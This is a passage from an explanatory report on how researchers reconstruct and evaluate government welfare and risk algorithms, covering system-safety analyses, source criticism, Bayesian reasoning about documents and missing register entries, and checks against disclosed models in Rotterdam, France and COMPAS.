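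The interviewees did not mention four ideas from system safety: explicit safety goals and constraints, attention to wider causes when designing a system, a worked-out control structure, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues argue that governments should pay these more attention. Their advice may be sound, but the interviews are weak evidence that practitioners overlook these ideas. The researchers asked broadly about "the risks" and how to reduce them, and the interviewees were not safety engineers, so even someone who watches for drift every day might not have brought it up.

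The researchers also claim that their interviews support a systems view of machine learning. They were unlikely to find otherwise, because they took their first set of codes from systems theory, and a theory in which people, organisations and software all matter can accommodate almost any worry about a government algorithm. They concede that their reasoning can't establish whether systems theory is the best or only framework to use.

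### Inside one register entry

The study with the closest access, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), examines a single entry in a Dutch city's algorithm register. It gives the city a fictitious name but identifies the tool as Avola. Avola applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker, who makes the decision. It doesn't learn from data, so many of the usual worries about machine learning don't apply.

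The eight participants were four municipal employees, two staff members of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a first map of the system, and six of the participants corrected and extended it in workshops. The city also let the researchers read its unpublished fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA).

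| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Register entry | Datasets, legal basis, the caseworker's final say, a complaints route, and the fact that the city had done two impact assessments |
| Municipal staff | Aldermen, the politicians who run the city, approve or reject the tool; complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case |
| Civil society staff | Further complaints routes, such as the courts; doubts about who did the assessments, when, and for which software version |
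| Ombudsman staff | Counsellors and support organisations; the possibility that government databases hold outdated information |
| Impact assessment | Incident reports go to the developer; nobody tracks error metrics |

The last row is the most important for safety. The city answered the FRAIA's question about error metrics by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count, the city had little basis for calling them marginal. De Troya and colleagues point out that the developer may test the tool rigorously even though the assessment doesn't mention it. In their interview questions, they also quoted a FRAIA passage about a lack of "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm" and asked why the city had deployed Avola anyway. The paper doesn't give the answer.

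The researchers used this material to build four loss scenarios that start with one mistake. Because a database is out of date, Avola advises against a benefit, and the caseworker, who trusts it as a tool that simply "implements the law", agrees. The applicant complains, but the city handles complaints one by one and never notices a pattern, so nobody asks the developer for a correction. The ombudsman can't find out how the developer tested the legal rules. Finally, a civil society group that wants to sue has no error figures to show a judge.

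The researchers say these scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone. That is convincing for the second scenario, which depends on the missing error metrics, but less so for the first. A desk researcher who read that caseworkers have the final say and knew the literature on people deferring to computers could easily have written it. The team spoke to no caseworkers, so its version also rests on that literature. Nobody tried the analysis with the register alone, and the paper lists the FRAIA and the staff interviews among the sources for the first map, so it is hard to separate what each source contributed.

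The two ombudsman employees added the least to the map, and they objected to the exercise. One called it "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person who complains. The other noted that the line between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps can't convey the human story and are unlikely to mean much to the people affected. The objection also matters in practice, because the map shows a wrongful refusal as one arrow. It doesn't show whether the applicant missed a rent payment, or gave up after the first letter and so never appears in the complaints.

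### Who decides what counts as a loss?

Choosing losses is easy in aviation, because everyone agrees that a crash is one. Segeren and colleagues argue that social security has no such consensus, because people disagree politically about what "safe" means. Their list of losses includes both people using benefits unjustly and people facing disproportionate investigations. A stricter check may well reduce the first while increasing the second, and STPA offers no way to weigh them against each other.

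Political priorities also change. In the early 2010s Dutch politicians wanted efficiency and action against fraud. After the scandal they wanted care, and lately efficiency has returned to favour. An STPA done in 2013 might have ranked fraud as the top concern and treated the monitoring list as a safeguard. The actor analysis identified these competing values, but Segeren acknowledges that the study's STPA didn't explicitly use them.

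The American team counted more scrutiny from law enforcement as a loss to patients. A state official who supports the programme because it helps catch illegal sales might call the same scrutiny a benefit. In the Avola study, the participants worked on the map while the researchers carried out the rest of the STPA. One of the losses in their published excerpt is "system performance deterioration", a phrase applicants would be unlikely to use. No applicants took part, although the ombudsman and civil society staff may have represented some of their concerns.

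Someone has to write the first list of losses, and an advantage of STPA is that others can then criticize it. Judging by the lack of explicit safety goals in the interviews by Delfos and colleagues, the agency itself often hasn't written one. An outside analyst could also run the analysis once with the losses an agency would name and once with those a claimants' group would name, then report which hazards appear in only one version, but none of the five studies did this.

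### What access added

| Study | What public documents could support | What needed access |
|---|---|---|
| Jatho and colleagues | Doctors may refuse treatment to protect their ratings | Nothing, but the error rates come from re-created models |
| Enbergs and colleagues | All three mechanisms, once PwC's report was public | The misread tick and the time on the list, which PwC found in internal systems |
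| Segeren and colleagues | The algorithm coordinator had no formal powers | Hard to say, because the paper reports interviews and documents together |
| Delfos and colleagues | Little, since the study consists of interviews | Fear of openness; organisations misreading each other's data |
| De Troya and colleagues | The register mentions impact assessments but not their findings | The missing error metrics; who handles complaints |

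Documents were enough to identify hazards that follow from rules, powers and incentives. Researchers needed an insider, or a report by someone who had been inside, to learn what staff believed and whether anyone was counting mistakes. But access didn't guarantee numbers. The Avola team had the impact assessment but couldn't give an error rate because the city had none.

The evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Dobbe co-wrote four of the five studies, all from Delft and all about the Netherlands, and Enbergs worked on two of them. Each of the two papers from the 2025 conference describes itself as the first of its kind. A separate American team produced the fifth study, on prescriptions, but Jatho and Kroll, who both worked on it, have also published with Rismani, Dobbe's co-author on the study of the insulin doser and the image generators. The researchers use the same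 theory and interpret it in largely the same way. No two of the five studies analyse the same system, so readers can't tell whether a second team would have found the same hazards.

The Netherlands is also an unusually favourable place for this work. It has a large register, a city that let researchers read an unflattering assessment, and a scandal that led the tax administration to pay for an investigation of its own database. Without that investigation, outsiders might never have learned that the "1x1" box existed or that debt collectors misread it. Delfos and colleagues warn that their findings may differ in countries such as the United States or Singapore, where governments regulate and use machine learning differently.

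## How much does a document, or a missing one, prove?

Almost everything outsiders know about the "1x1" tick comes from PwC, whose client was the Dutch tax administration. Some of the findings embarrassed the client, which is a reason to believe them. But PwC depended on what the benefits directorate made available, and its draft put the number of people with the tick far lower than the final report did. Historians weigh such things through source criticism, which means asking who wrote a document, for whom, when, about which version of the thing it describes, and with what interest.

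### Questioning a document

It is often hard to tell who wrote a government document. According to World History Sources' teaching guide *Official Documents*, people commonly write "the government said" even when they would struggle to name anyone involved. A data scientist may draft a register entry, then a lawyer may delete the cut-off score and a press officer may soften the rest. A blank field therefore doesn't prove that the developers didn't know the answer.

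How much a document proves also depends on its intended reader. Heller (2023), in *Rethinking Historical Methods in Organization Studies*, separates the records an organisation keeps as it works from the texts it writes for an audience. Historians of organisations tend to prefer the records, because managers have less influence over them. For an algorithm, the records would include error logs and minutes of meetings about retraining, while annual reports and register entries are written for an audience. Such texts can still be good evidence of what managers wanted. One example is the white paper in which Spain's social security institute wrote of fighting fraud with big data, though it is poor evidence of what the sick-leave models do.

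Working records can mislead as well. The sociologist John Scott (1990) criticises an older view that documents people write to get a job done deserve privileged status, because error and bias affect them too. An analyst who trusted the categories in the Dutch fraud database would have got the facts wrong about its misfiled entries, even though nobody made those entries to impress an outsider.

Scott proposes four tests for any piece of evidence.

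| Test | What it checks | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether the evidence is genuine and its origin is known | Leaked code may be a version the agency never ran |
| Credibility | Whether it is free from error and distortion | DWP's record leaves the disparities to a linked document |
| Representativeness | Whether it is typical of its kind and, if not, how untypical | Denmark's UDK released documents on four of a reported 60 models |
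| Meaning | Whether the researcher can tell what it means | The "1x1" tick meant a suspicion, but debt collectors took it as proof |

Scott accepts atypical evidence, provided researchers know how typical it is. The four Danish models are enough to show that at least one UDK model uses citizenship, but not that most do. Nobody outside UDK knows how the four differ from the rest.

Researchers can misread a document if they adopt an agency's categories without checking what they mean. If a spreadsheet labels 500 cases "fraud", the label might mean that a court convicted someone, that a caseworker stopped a payment or that a claimant never answered a letter. An error rate calculated from that column would measure something different under each definition.

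### Four tests of a claim

Once a document has passed these checks, the analyst has to decide how far it supports a particular claim. Political scientists do this with a method called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. He sets out four tests, adapted from work by Andrew Bennett, who built on Stephen Van Evera's categories. The tests differ in how finding or not finding the evidence affects a claim.

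| Test | Evidence found | Evidence not found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | Claim: Spain's sick-leave models look for fraud. Evidence: the white paper on big data |
| Hoop | The claim stays in the running | The claim is out | Claim: the Dutch fraud database fed the benefits directorate's risk model. Evidence: a data link between the two |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | Some doubt | Claim: a Danish fraud model uses citizenship. Evidence: citizenship among the inputs in the released documents |
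| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are out | The claim is out | Claim: Rotterdam's fraud model uses a certain variable. Evidence: that variable in the complete model file |

The Danish and Rotterdam examples differ because the Danish documents were redacted. If citizenship had been missing from them, UDK might have blacked it out, so its absence wouldn't have shown that the model didn't use it. If a variable is missing from Rotterdam's complete model file, the model didn't use it, as long as that is the file the city used.

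Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can serve as a different test depending on the analyst's assumptions. In the Dutch hoop test, PwC reported that, as far as it knew, the database did not feed the model. If PwC had seen every system, its finding would rule out the claim that the database fed the model. Because PwC saw only some of them, the finding seriously weakens the claim but does not rule it out.

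Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four categories because evidence supports a claim to varying degrees, which the labels obscure. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% probability if the hypothesis was true and 5% if it was false. The evidence was therefore four times as probable if the hypothesis was true, which is useful but far from conclusive.

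### Putting a number on it

The number four in that illustration is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule uses it to update a belief:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds express a belief before the evidence is taken into account, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. A belief of 20% means prior odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 4, or 50%.

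Suppose an analyst wants to know whether caseworkers judge each flag from a fraud model or approve nearly all of them, and thinks the two equally likely. The agency promises on its website that a caseworker reviews every case. An agency with careful caseworkers would almost certainly publish that sentence (say 95%), but so would an agency whose caseworkers approve nearly every flag (say 90%). The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the promise raises the analyst's belief in careful review from 50% to 51%.

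Suppose an FOI release includes a manager's email complaining that staff dismiss too many flags. The email might have a 20% chance of existing and reaching the analyst if staff use their judgement, and a 2% chance if they don't. That ratio of 10 raises the analyst's belief that staff use their judgement from 50% to 91%. The email is much stronger evidence than the promise, even though the promise is official and addresses the question directly.

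In both examples, the evidence is that somebody wrote something, and what they wrote may or may not be true. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating all testimony this way. They advise against first giving a source a fixed reliability score, because a source's reasons to mislead depend on what the truth is. For example, a press officer has no reason to lie about caseworkers if they do their job well.

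The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman work through a Chilean case from 2005, when the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly challenged the opposition after its candidate complained about inequality. Government informants recalled that several earlier attempts to end the subsidy had failed because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than if Chile's consensual institutions were the cause, since the same institutions had existed during the failed attempts. The ratio was only about two when they compared Fairfield's explanation with a third, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

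DWP found that its model for benefit advances was more likely to flag people who weren't UK nationals. This is strong evidence that at least one of the model's inputs is related to nationality, but it hardly helps to decide whether the model uses nationality itself or something correlated with it, such as how long a person has lived in Britain.

### What a missing register entry proves

Failing to find a system in a register that omits most systems is very weak evidence that the system doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that an agency runs a fraud model, then searches the national register and finds nothing. If the register holds 5% of all systems, as the Netherlands Court of Audit found for AI in 2024, the chance of finding nothing is 95% if the model exists and 100% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.95 and the probability from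 50% to about 49%.

| Share of systems in the register | A belief of 50% falls to | A belief of 80% falls to |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 49% | 79% |
| 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, discusses the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The motto is close to correct for a register with 5% coverage but badly wrong for one with 90% coverage.

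The calculation assumes that no agency registers a system it doesn't have, and that the researcher would recognise the right entry under whatever name the agency gave it. It also assumes that this fraud model was as likely to be registered as any other system, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The chance could be higher if the model counts as high-risk, because Dutch ministries promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. It could be lower because agencies often treat fraud detection as secret. If a register held 90% of all systems but only 20% of fraud models, a missing entry would reduce the probability that the agency has a fraud model to 44%, not 9%.

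Coverage also varies between agencies. A missing entry is some evidence of absence in Amsterdam, which uses the register heavily, but almost none in Maastricht, which had published no entries. If a British tool is so secret that officials won't confirm it exists, the British register would look the same whether or not the tool existed.

Often nobody has measured the coverage. The philosopher Timothy McGrew offers a way to estimate it, which Milstead applies to disputes about early Christianity in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew asks how likely it is that an author would have noticed the fact, that the author would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and become known to us. Multiplying the three gives a minimum for the chance of finding a mention, since news of the fact might also arrive by another route. If each is 90%, the chance is 73%, and finding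 no mention should raise our belief that the thing never existed from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, finding no mention should raise it only to just under 60%.

For a city's fraud model, noticing means that the official who fills in the register knows about the model. Bits of Freedom found poor inventories at large municipalities, so this is far from certain. Suppose the official has a 70% chance of knowing about the model and then a 50% chance of publishing an entry, and the researcher has a 90% chance of finding that entry. If the model exists, the researcher then has about a 32% chance of finding an entry for it, so a missing entry lowers the belief that it exists only from 50% to 41%. The search settles very little, even though two of the three guesses sound fairly favourable to the register.

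Silence is even weaker evidence when it comes second-hand. Milstead discusses an argument that an early bishop, Papias, didn't know certain gospels because a later historian, Eusebius, doesn't mention that he did. For a mention to reach us, Papias would have had to notice the gospels, write about them and have his writing survive, and then Eusebius would have had to do the same with what Papias wrote. If each of these six conditions had a 95% chance of being met, silence would still raise a 50% belief in non-existence to 79%. At 60% each, it would raise it to only about 51%. A researcher who finds no trace of a fraud model in an audit report is in a similar position if the auditors relied on a questionnaire. For the model to appear in the report, the agency had to know about it and report it, and the auditors had to think it worth mentioning.

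*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* also argues that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between what it wants its audience to believe and outside constraints on what it may say. An agency that would rather not discuss its fraud model can leave it out of a voluntary register without penalty. If someone files an FOI request for the model's documentation, however, the agency is legally required to respond, and a false denial is risky. The reply "We hold no such records" is therefore much stronger evidence that there is no model than a missing register entry is. It still doesn't rule the model out, because the official may have searched for the wrong name or the vendor may hold the documents.

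### Three reports or one?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that an agency's model uses nationality. Three news reports then appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 64. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of about 94%.

If all three reporters relied on the same FOI release, the researcher has one piece of evidence with a ratio of 4, and the belief rises to 50%. The second and third reports add nothing because, once the release exists, they are about as likely to appear whether or not the researcher's interpretation of it is correct. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that entering the same fact twice does not change the result if the analyst applies the rules of probability correctly, so the mistake lies in treating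 the repeats as new facts.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. One of the reporters may have read the same release but also phoned a former employee, who confirmed part of it. If the second and third reports each contribute a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 9 and the belief rises to about 69%.

Different kinds of sources can depend on each other too. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who, in December, tells a researcher a story that a newspaper printed in May. The informant might have witnessed the events or read about them in the newspaper. In the Chilean study, they combined interviews with a finance ministry official and the former president into one piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed the reform and shared an analysis of it.

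Lighthouse shared its Danish documents with Amnesty International, so their descriptions of the same UDK model may come from the same file. A reader should check this before counting them as two sources. A repeated mistake can also look well established, as happened with accounts of COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. Researchers can often spot a shared origin when accounts contain the same odd phrase, unusually precise number or error.

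### What officials do with the advice

Even three independent copies of a caseworker manual would show only what the agency wants its caseworkers to do. Safety researchers distinguish work as described from work as done, and actual practice can be better or worse than the description.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The study found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

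The Dutch debt collectors deferred to a tick that was never meant as proof, while Allegheny's hotline staff, who needed permission to disagree with the score, did not simply defer to it. An outsider who had read only the procedures might have predicted the opposite. The Allegheny result doesn't show that human review works in general, because hotline staff have information about the allegation in front of them, while a fraud investigator may start with little more than a name and a score.

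Desk researchers can sometimes find traces of actual practice. Override counts are best, if the agency keeps them. Complaints to an ombudsman, evidence from a union and internal reminders can also help. If a manager reminds staff to write down their reasons before stopping a payment, some of them have probably not been doing so. These traces exaggerate problems, because people rarely write about a rule that everyone follows. They are much better evidence that a problem occurs than that it is common.

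### When the model changes and the record doesn't

A document may be accurate when it is written and wrong a year later. This is a particular risk when an agency rents software, because the vendor can retrain the model, change a cut-off or replace the language model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. The agency's register entry stays the same unless the vendor reports the change and the agency updates the entry.

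Registers have already become outdated in simpler ways, as the British record for the domestic abuse tool did. If an agency also withholds the model's version, as DWP does, outsiders can't tell which of its older documents still apply.

A rough calculation shows how quickly an undated claim becomes unreliable. If a model has a 20% chance of an important change each year, an accurate description has an 80% chance of still being right after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three. The real rate of change may be much lower for a statute-based decision tree and much higher for a chatbot. The Spanish sick-leave models went years without an update, so an old description of them might still be accurate.

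The simplest precaution is to attach a date and, if possible, a version to every claim. "The model used citizenship in the documents released in early 2024" remains true even if the agency later changes the model, but "the model uses citizenship" may not. Researchers can also request contract amendments, release notes and the log of model versions, which is an item in Amnesty International's template. If the log ends in 2022, the model may not have changed since then, or someone may have stopped updating the log.

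### Are the probabilities invented?

Most of the probabilities above are guesses, which is a serious objection to the method and one that Fairfield and Charman raise themselves. A physicist can often derive a likelihood from a theory and a description of the instrument. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for estimating the probability of a manager's email, so a figure of 20% may just give a vague hunch false precision. They add that if we give a range instead, its endpoints are just as arbitrary. They also found the method laborious. Their appendix on the Chilean case alone is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

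*A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) gives the usual reply, credited to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, that researchers had to make these judgements anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them transparent. Someone who writes that three reports "strongly suggest" a nationality variable has already decided how much each report is worth and whether the reports are independent, but the reader can't see those decisions. If two researchers write their numbers down, they can find out whether they disagree about the starting belief, the source's honesty or the independence of the reports.

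Ranges can also show that an inference is weak, even if nobody can defend their exact limits. In the earlier example of the three reports, the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and the ratio for each report could be from 2 to 6.

| Origin of the reports | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 47% | 99% |
| One shared FOI release | 18% | 80% |

If the reports share a source, no combination of values in these ranges makes the claim nearly certain. The researcher's time is better spent finding out where the reporters got their information than arguing over whether the ratio should be 3 or 5. The result in the register example depends even less on the assumptions, because at 5% coverage a missing entry lowers the belief by little more than one percentage point, whatever the researcher believed beforehand.

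Some conclusions will depend on the guesses, especially when the evidence points in different directions. Fairfield and Charman warn that small changes in the numbers can then reverse the result. In such cases it is more honest to publish the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors, or to explain the reasoning in words without numbers.

A researcher can also work backwards from a conclusion to the strength of evidence it requires. Raising a belief from 20% to 90% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 36. If the only evidence is a press officer's statement that the model is fair, that statement would have to be 36 times more probable from an agency with a fair model than from one with an unfair model.

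## How well do these reconstructions hold up when they are checked?

Researchers can test a finished reconstruction by giving the same material to a second analyst and seeing whether the results match, which is a test of inter-rater reliability. They can also wait until the agency releases its code or data and check which claims were right. Nearly all the evidence on inter-rater reliability comes from accident research.

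### Would a second analyst agree?

The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in 2014, and several research teams later analysed why. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares two of these analyses that used STAMP with two that used AcciMap, the older mapping method. The two STAMP studies shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap studies shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP study and an AcciMap study was as low as 8%.

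Each of the first two figures depends on a single pair of studies, so one unusual analysis could have changed it a lot. The 8%, which Filho and colleagues treat as a measure of validity, is harder to interpret because two methods can disagree either when one is wrong or when they divide up the same events differently.

Hulme and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty people with safety-related jobs analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They used CAST, AcciMap and a newer method, with an hour for each, and repeated all three analyses four weeks later. The researchers compared analysts with one another using the second-round results from ten of the more experienced participants.

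They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses four counts. A hit (H) is a place where analysts A and B both put a causal factor. A false alarm (FA) is a place that only A chose, a miss (M) is one that only B chose, and a correct rejection (CR) is one that neither chose.

**MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]**

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means perfect agreement, and random sorting would give about 0. Suppose two analysts each assign 17 factors to 14 places in a control structure, as the CAST participants did, and agree on nine of them. That makes nine hits, eight false alarms, eight misses and 213 correct rejections. Their percentage agreement would be 93%, mostly because of the pairings that neither analyst chose, but their MCC would be 0.49. If they agreed on only six factors, the MCC would be 0.30.

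The median MCC in the study was 0.49 for CAST and 0.31 for AcciMap, both well below the 0.8 that the researchers call strong. The participants' scores also included a second task, so nine out of 17 is only a rough equivalent, but it illustrates what "moderate" agreement means.

The hit rates for each task help explain the difference. A hit rate is the share of one analyst's choices that the other also made.

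| Method | Task | Median hit rate between analysts |
|---|---|---:|
| CAST | Assign each factor to a place in the control structure | 0.61 |
| CAST | Classify the type of control or feedback failure | 0.56 |
| AcciMap | Assign each factor to a level of the system | 0.57 |
| AcciMap | Draw the links between factors | 0.27 |

The two methods did about equally well at assigning factors. AcciMap did worse overall mainly because its analysts drew different links, while the CAST participants didn't have to draw any. The researchers had given them a list of the causes and a finished control structure that already included the connections.

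A desk researcher has to find the causes and draw the control structure alone, often from incomplete documents, so the study didn't test the step that desk research depends on most. Hulme and colleagues acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures. How much lower is unknown, but the 0.27 for AcciMap's links suggests that agreement could be poor.

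CAST's lead over AcciMap is also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The tests used 90 comparisons per method, but these counted each pair of people twice, once in each direction, and the MCC is the same both ways. There were only 45 different pairs, all formed from the same ten people.

Participants were not very consistent with themselves either. Across all 30, the average MCC between each person's first CAST analysis and the one four weeks later was 0.47. Most had little experience with the method before six hours of training, so experts might be more consistent.

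Hulme and colleagues summarise a healthcare study in which three teams used AcciMap to analyse the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more about the frontline people and processes than about the organisation above them. This suggests a further problem for research on government, because outside studies of algorithms deal largely with the organisational level.

Agreement between analysts also doesn't show that they are right. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained participants' analyses matched one by experts. They concluded that none of the three methods tested, including CAST, produced satisfactory results. An expert analysis can be wrong too, but it is a reasonable benchmark when no better one exists.

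Results for STPA are mixed. In one test it found more risks than two other methods, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* and found that STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis. But a different person applied each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

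None of these experiments used a government algorithm. Two analysts studying a benefits agency could also agree perfectly because both believed the same misleading register entry. To check whether they were right, researchers need evidence that wasn't available when the analysts did their work.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people a year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. Public auditors who had seen the model's variables warned that including fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. In 2021, city councillor Richard Moti insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

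Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, and published their results in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The results showed that the auditors' concerns were justified. People who hadn't met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as those who had, and parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children.

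The reporters also found details an outsider could hardly have guessed. The model used 315 variables, 54 of them based on caseworkers' subjective judgements. One variable recorded whether a caseworker had written a general comment about the person. Any comment counted as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise had the same effect as criticism. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes went into the model. A researcher who drew a control structure from that manual would have left out the arrow from the notes to the score.

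Being young raised the score more than any other attribute the reporters tested. Representative training data would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had only 52. Someone who knew that age was an input might have suspected age discrimination, but would have needed the data to see how few young people the model was trained on.

A list of a model's variables does not show how far each one moves a person in the ranking, and even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. This model combined 500 decision trees, and being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. In one example, the reporters started with an imaginary recipient, a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th on a list where everyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. Changing the recipient's sex to female moved them 4,542 places closer to that threshold. Adding two children,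 a recent separation and trouble paying bills brought them to about 28,700th.

The reporters measured group differences among the 12,707 people in the training data, all of whom the city had investigated. The differences among all 30,000 recipients could be larger or smaller. The city refused to release data on whether investigators had found more violations in some groups than in others, so the reporters could show whom the model flagged, but not whether its flags were wrong more often for migrants or mothers.

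The code did not show how the city had used it either. It contained a test for bias, but Rotterdam's director of income told the reporters that the city had never run it. The director said the city had run similar tests and found some groups overrepresented among the highest scores. It is also unclear what cut-off the city used in practice. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) states that the top tenth of recipients were referred for investigation, which would be about 3,000 people, but puts the average number selected at 1,000.

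### The French family benefits agency

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since 2010. In late 2022 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked for documents on the algorithm, and a member of the Assemblée nationale asked the government for a complete list of its variables. Critics already argued that the agency targeted poor people, and they had some evidence. The researcher Vincent Dubois had used aggregate statistics to show that the agency's checks fell heavily on people in precarious situations.

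Officials disagreed, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*. One local director called the algorithm "neutral" and "the opposite of discrimination" because nobody could explain why it had selected a file. The agency also argued that the highest scores didn't always go to the poorest people.

The agency eventually released code for two older models, which La Quadrature and a team from Le Monde and Lighthouse analysed separately. Both groups found that having a low income or receiving minimum income benefit or disability benefit could raise the score. So the critics were right about the direction of these effects, at least with other variables held constant.

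The models used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a household and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

**risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))**

The same event can therefore matter much more to one household than to another. Suppose a separation adds 0.5 to the total. A household with a total of −3 would see its score rise from about 0.05 to 0.08, while one with a total of 0 would go from 0.50 to 0.62. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* uses 0.6 as an approximate cut-off because 89% of flagged recipients scored at least that high. The separation would put the second household above that cut-off and leave the first far below it.

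One variable counted the months since a recipient had last emailed the agency. An email in the past two months lowered the score, one from three or four months ago raised it, and one from five months ago lowered it again. A recipient who would otherwise score 0.52 could cross the cut-off just because of when they last emailed. Someone who knew only that the model used "contacts with the agency" would have had no reason to expect this pattern.

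The profile scores in the Lighthouse analysis call for some caution because they don't come from real households. A person who works and receives disability benefit scored 0.66 on average, against 0.33 for a family with a stable income. The reporters calculated these averages by varying all the other variables between their lowest and highest possible effects. In real households, these variables are often related. Having a teenager raises the score, for example, but parents of teenagers are often over 34, which lowers it. The average for real people who work and receive disability benefit could therefore be quite different.

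An outsider who assumed that France's model was trained like Rotterdam's would have been wrong. Rotterdam trained its model partly on people it had investigated because of tips or checks on particular groups. CNAF trained its model on random checks, which avoids much of the resulting bias. The model also seems to have found errors much more often than random selection would. About 35% of the households it flagged had to repay money, compared with roughly 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. The periods differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

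La Quadrature also predicted that CNAF would respond by announcing a fairer model, and argued that any model designed to find overpayments would still target the most disadvantaged. These claims could be tested against later disclosures, and in January 2026 CNAF published an account of its new model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

| Feature | What CNAF reports about the new model |
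|---|---|
| Minimum income benefit | Raises the risk |
| Income above 1.5 times the minimum wage | Lowers the risk |
| Disability benefits | Considered, but dropped during statistical selection |
| Address, sex and nationality | Excluded |
| Emails, logins and other contact with the agency | Excluded |
| Earlier checks or disputes | Excluded |

The broad prediction seems to have been right, since poorer households still get higher scores, all else being equal. But the agency has replaced the French model that the 2023 investigations described, and some of the strongest criticisms of it, such as those about its treatment of disabled workers and the strange effect of emails, no longer apply.

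CNAF's own statements about its system have not been reliable either. In 2023 it said the goal was to classify files by complexity, not to "establish a risk score", but its 2026 document describes a rating of the risk of overpayment. According to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the agency published the new model on 15 January 2026, then filed a brief five days later that still defended the secrecy of the current code and didn't mention the publication. CNAF's director said in 2023 that the agency had never audited its models for bias. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that a 2025 internal study identified discriminatory effects.

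Official figures don't always settle whether press figures are right. Lighthouse wrote that high scores led to nearly 70% of the agency's intensive investigations. CNAF says the model led to 46% of on-site checks in 2024. But it also says that the model produced 166,000 checks, a third of them on site, and that there were 91,000 on-site checks in total. A third of 166,000 is about 55,000, or 61% of the on-site total. Readers therefore can't simply replace 70% with 46%. The press figure may have been right for earlier years, and the agency may have counted something differently.

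### Mistaking a form for a model

COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, comes with a questionnaire of more than a hundred questions. Many outside accounts treated the questionnaire as the list of inputs to the score. The company behind COMPAS later said that the risk score used only a handful of the answers, and that most of the others helped assess what help a person needed. The code is still secret, so this correction depends largely on the company's word. Many people repeated the original mistake because they relied on the same document.

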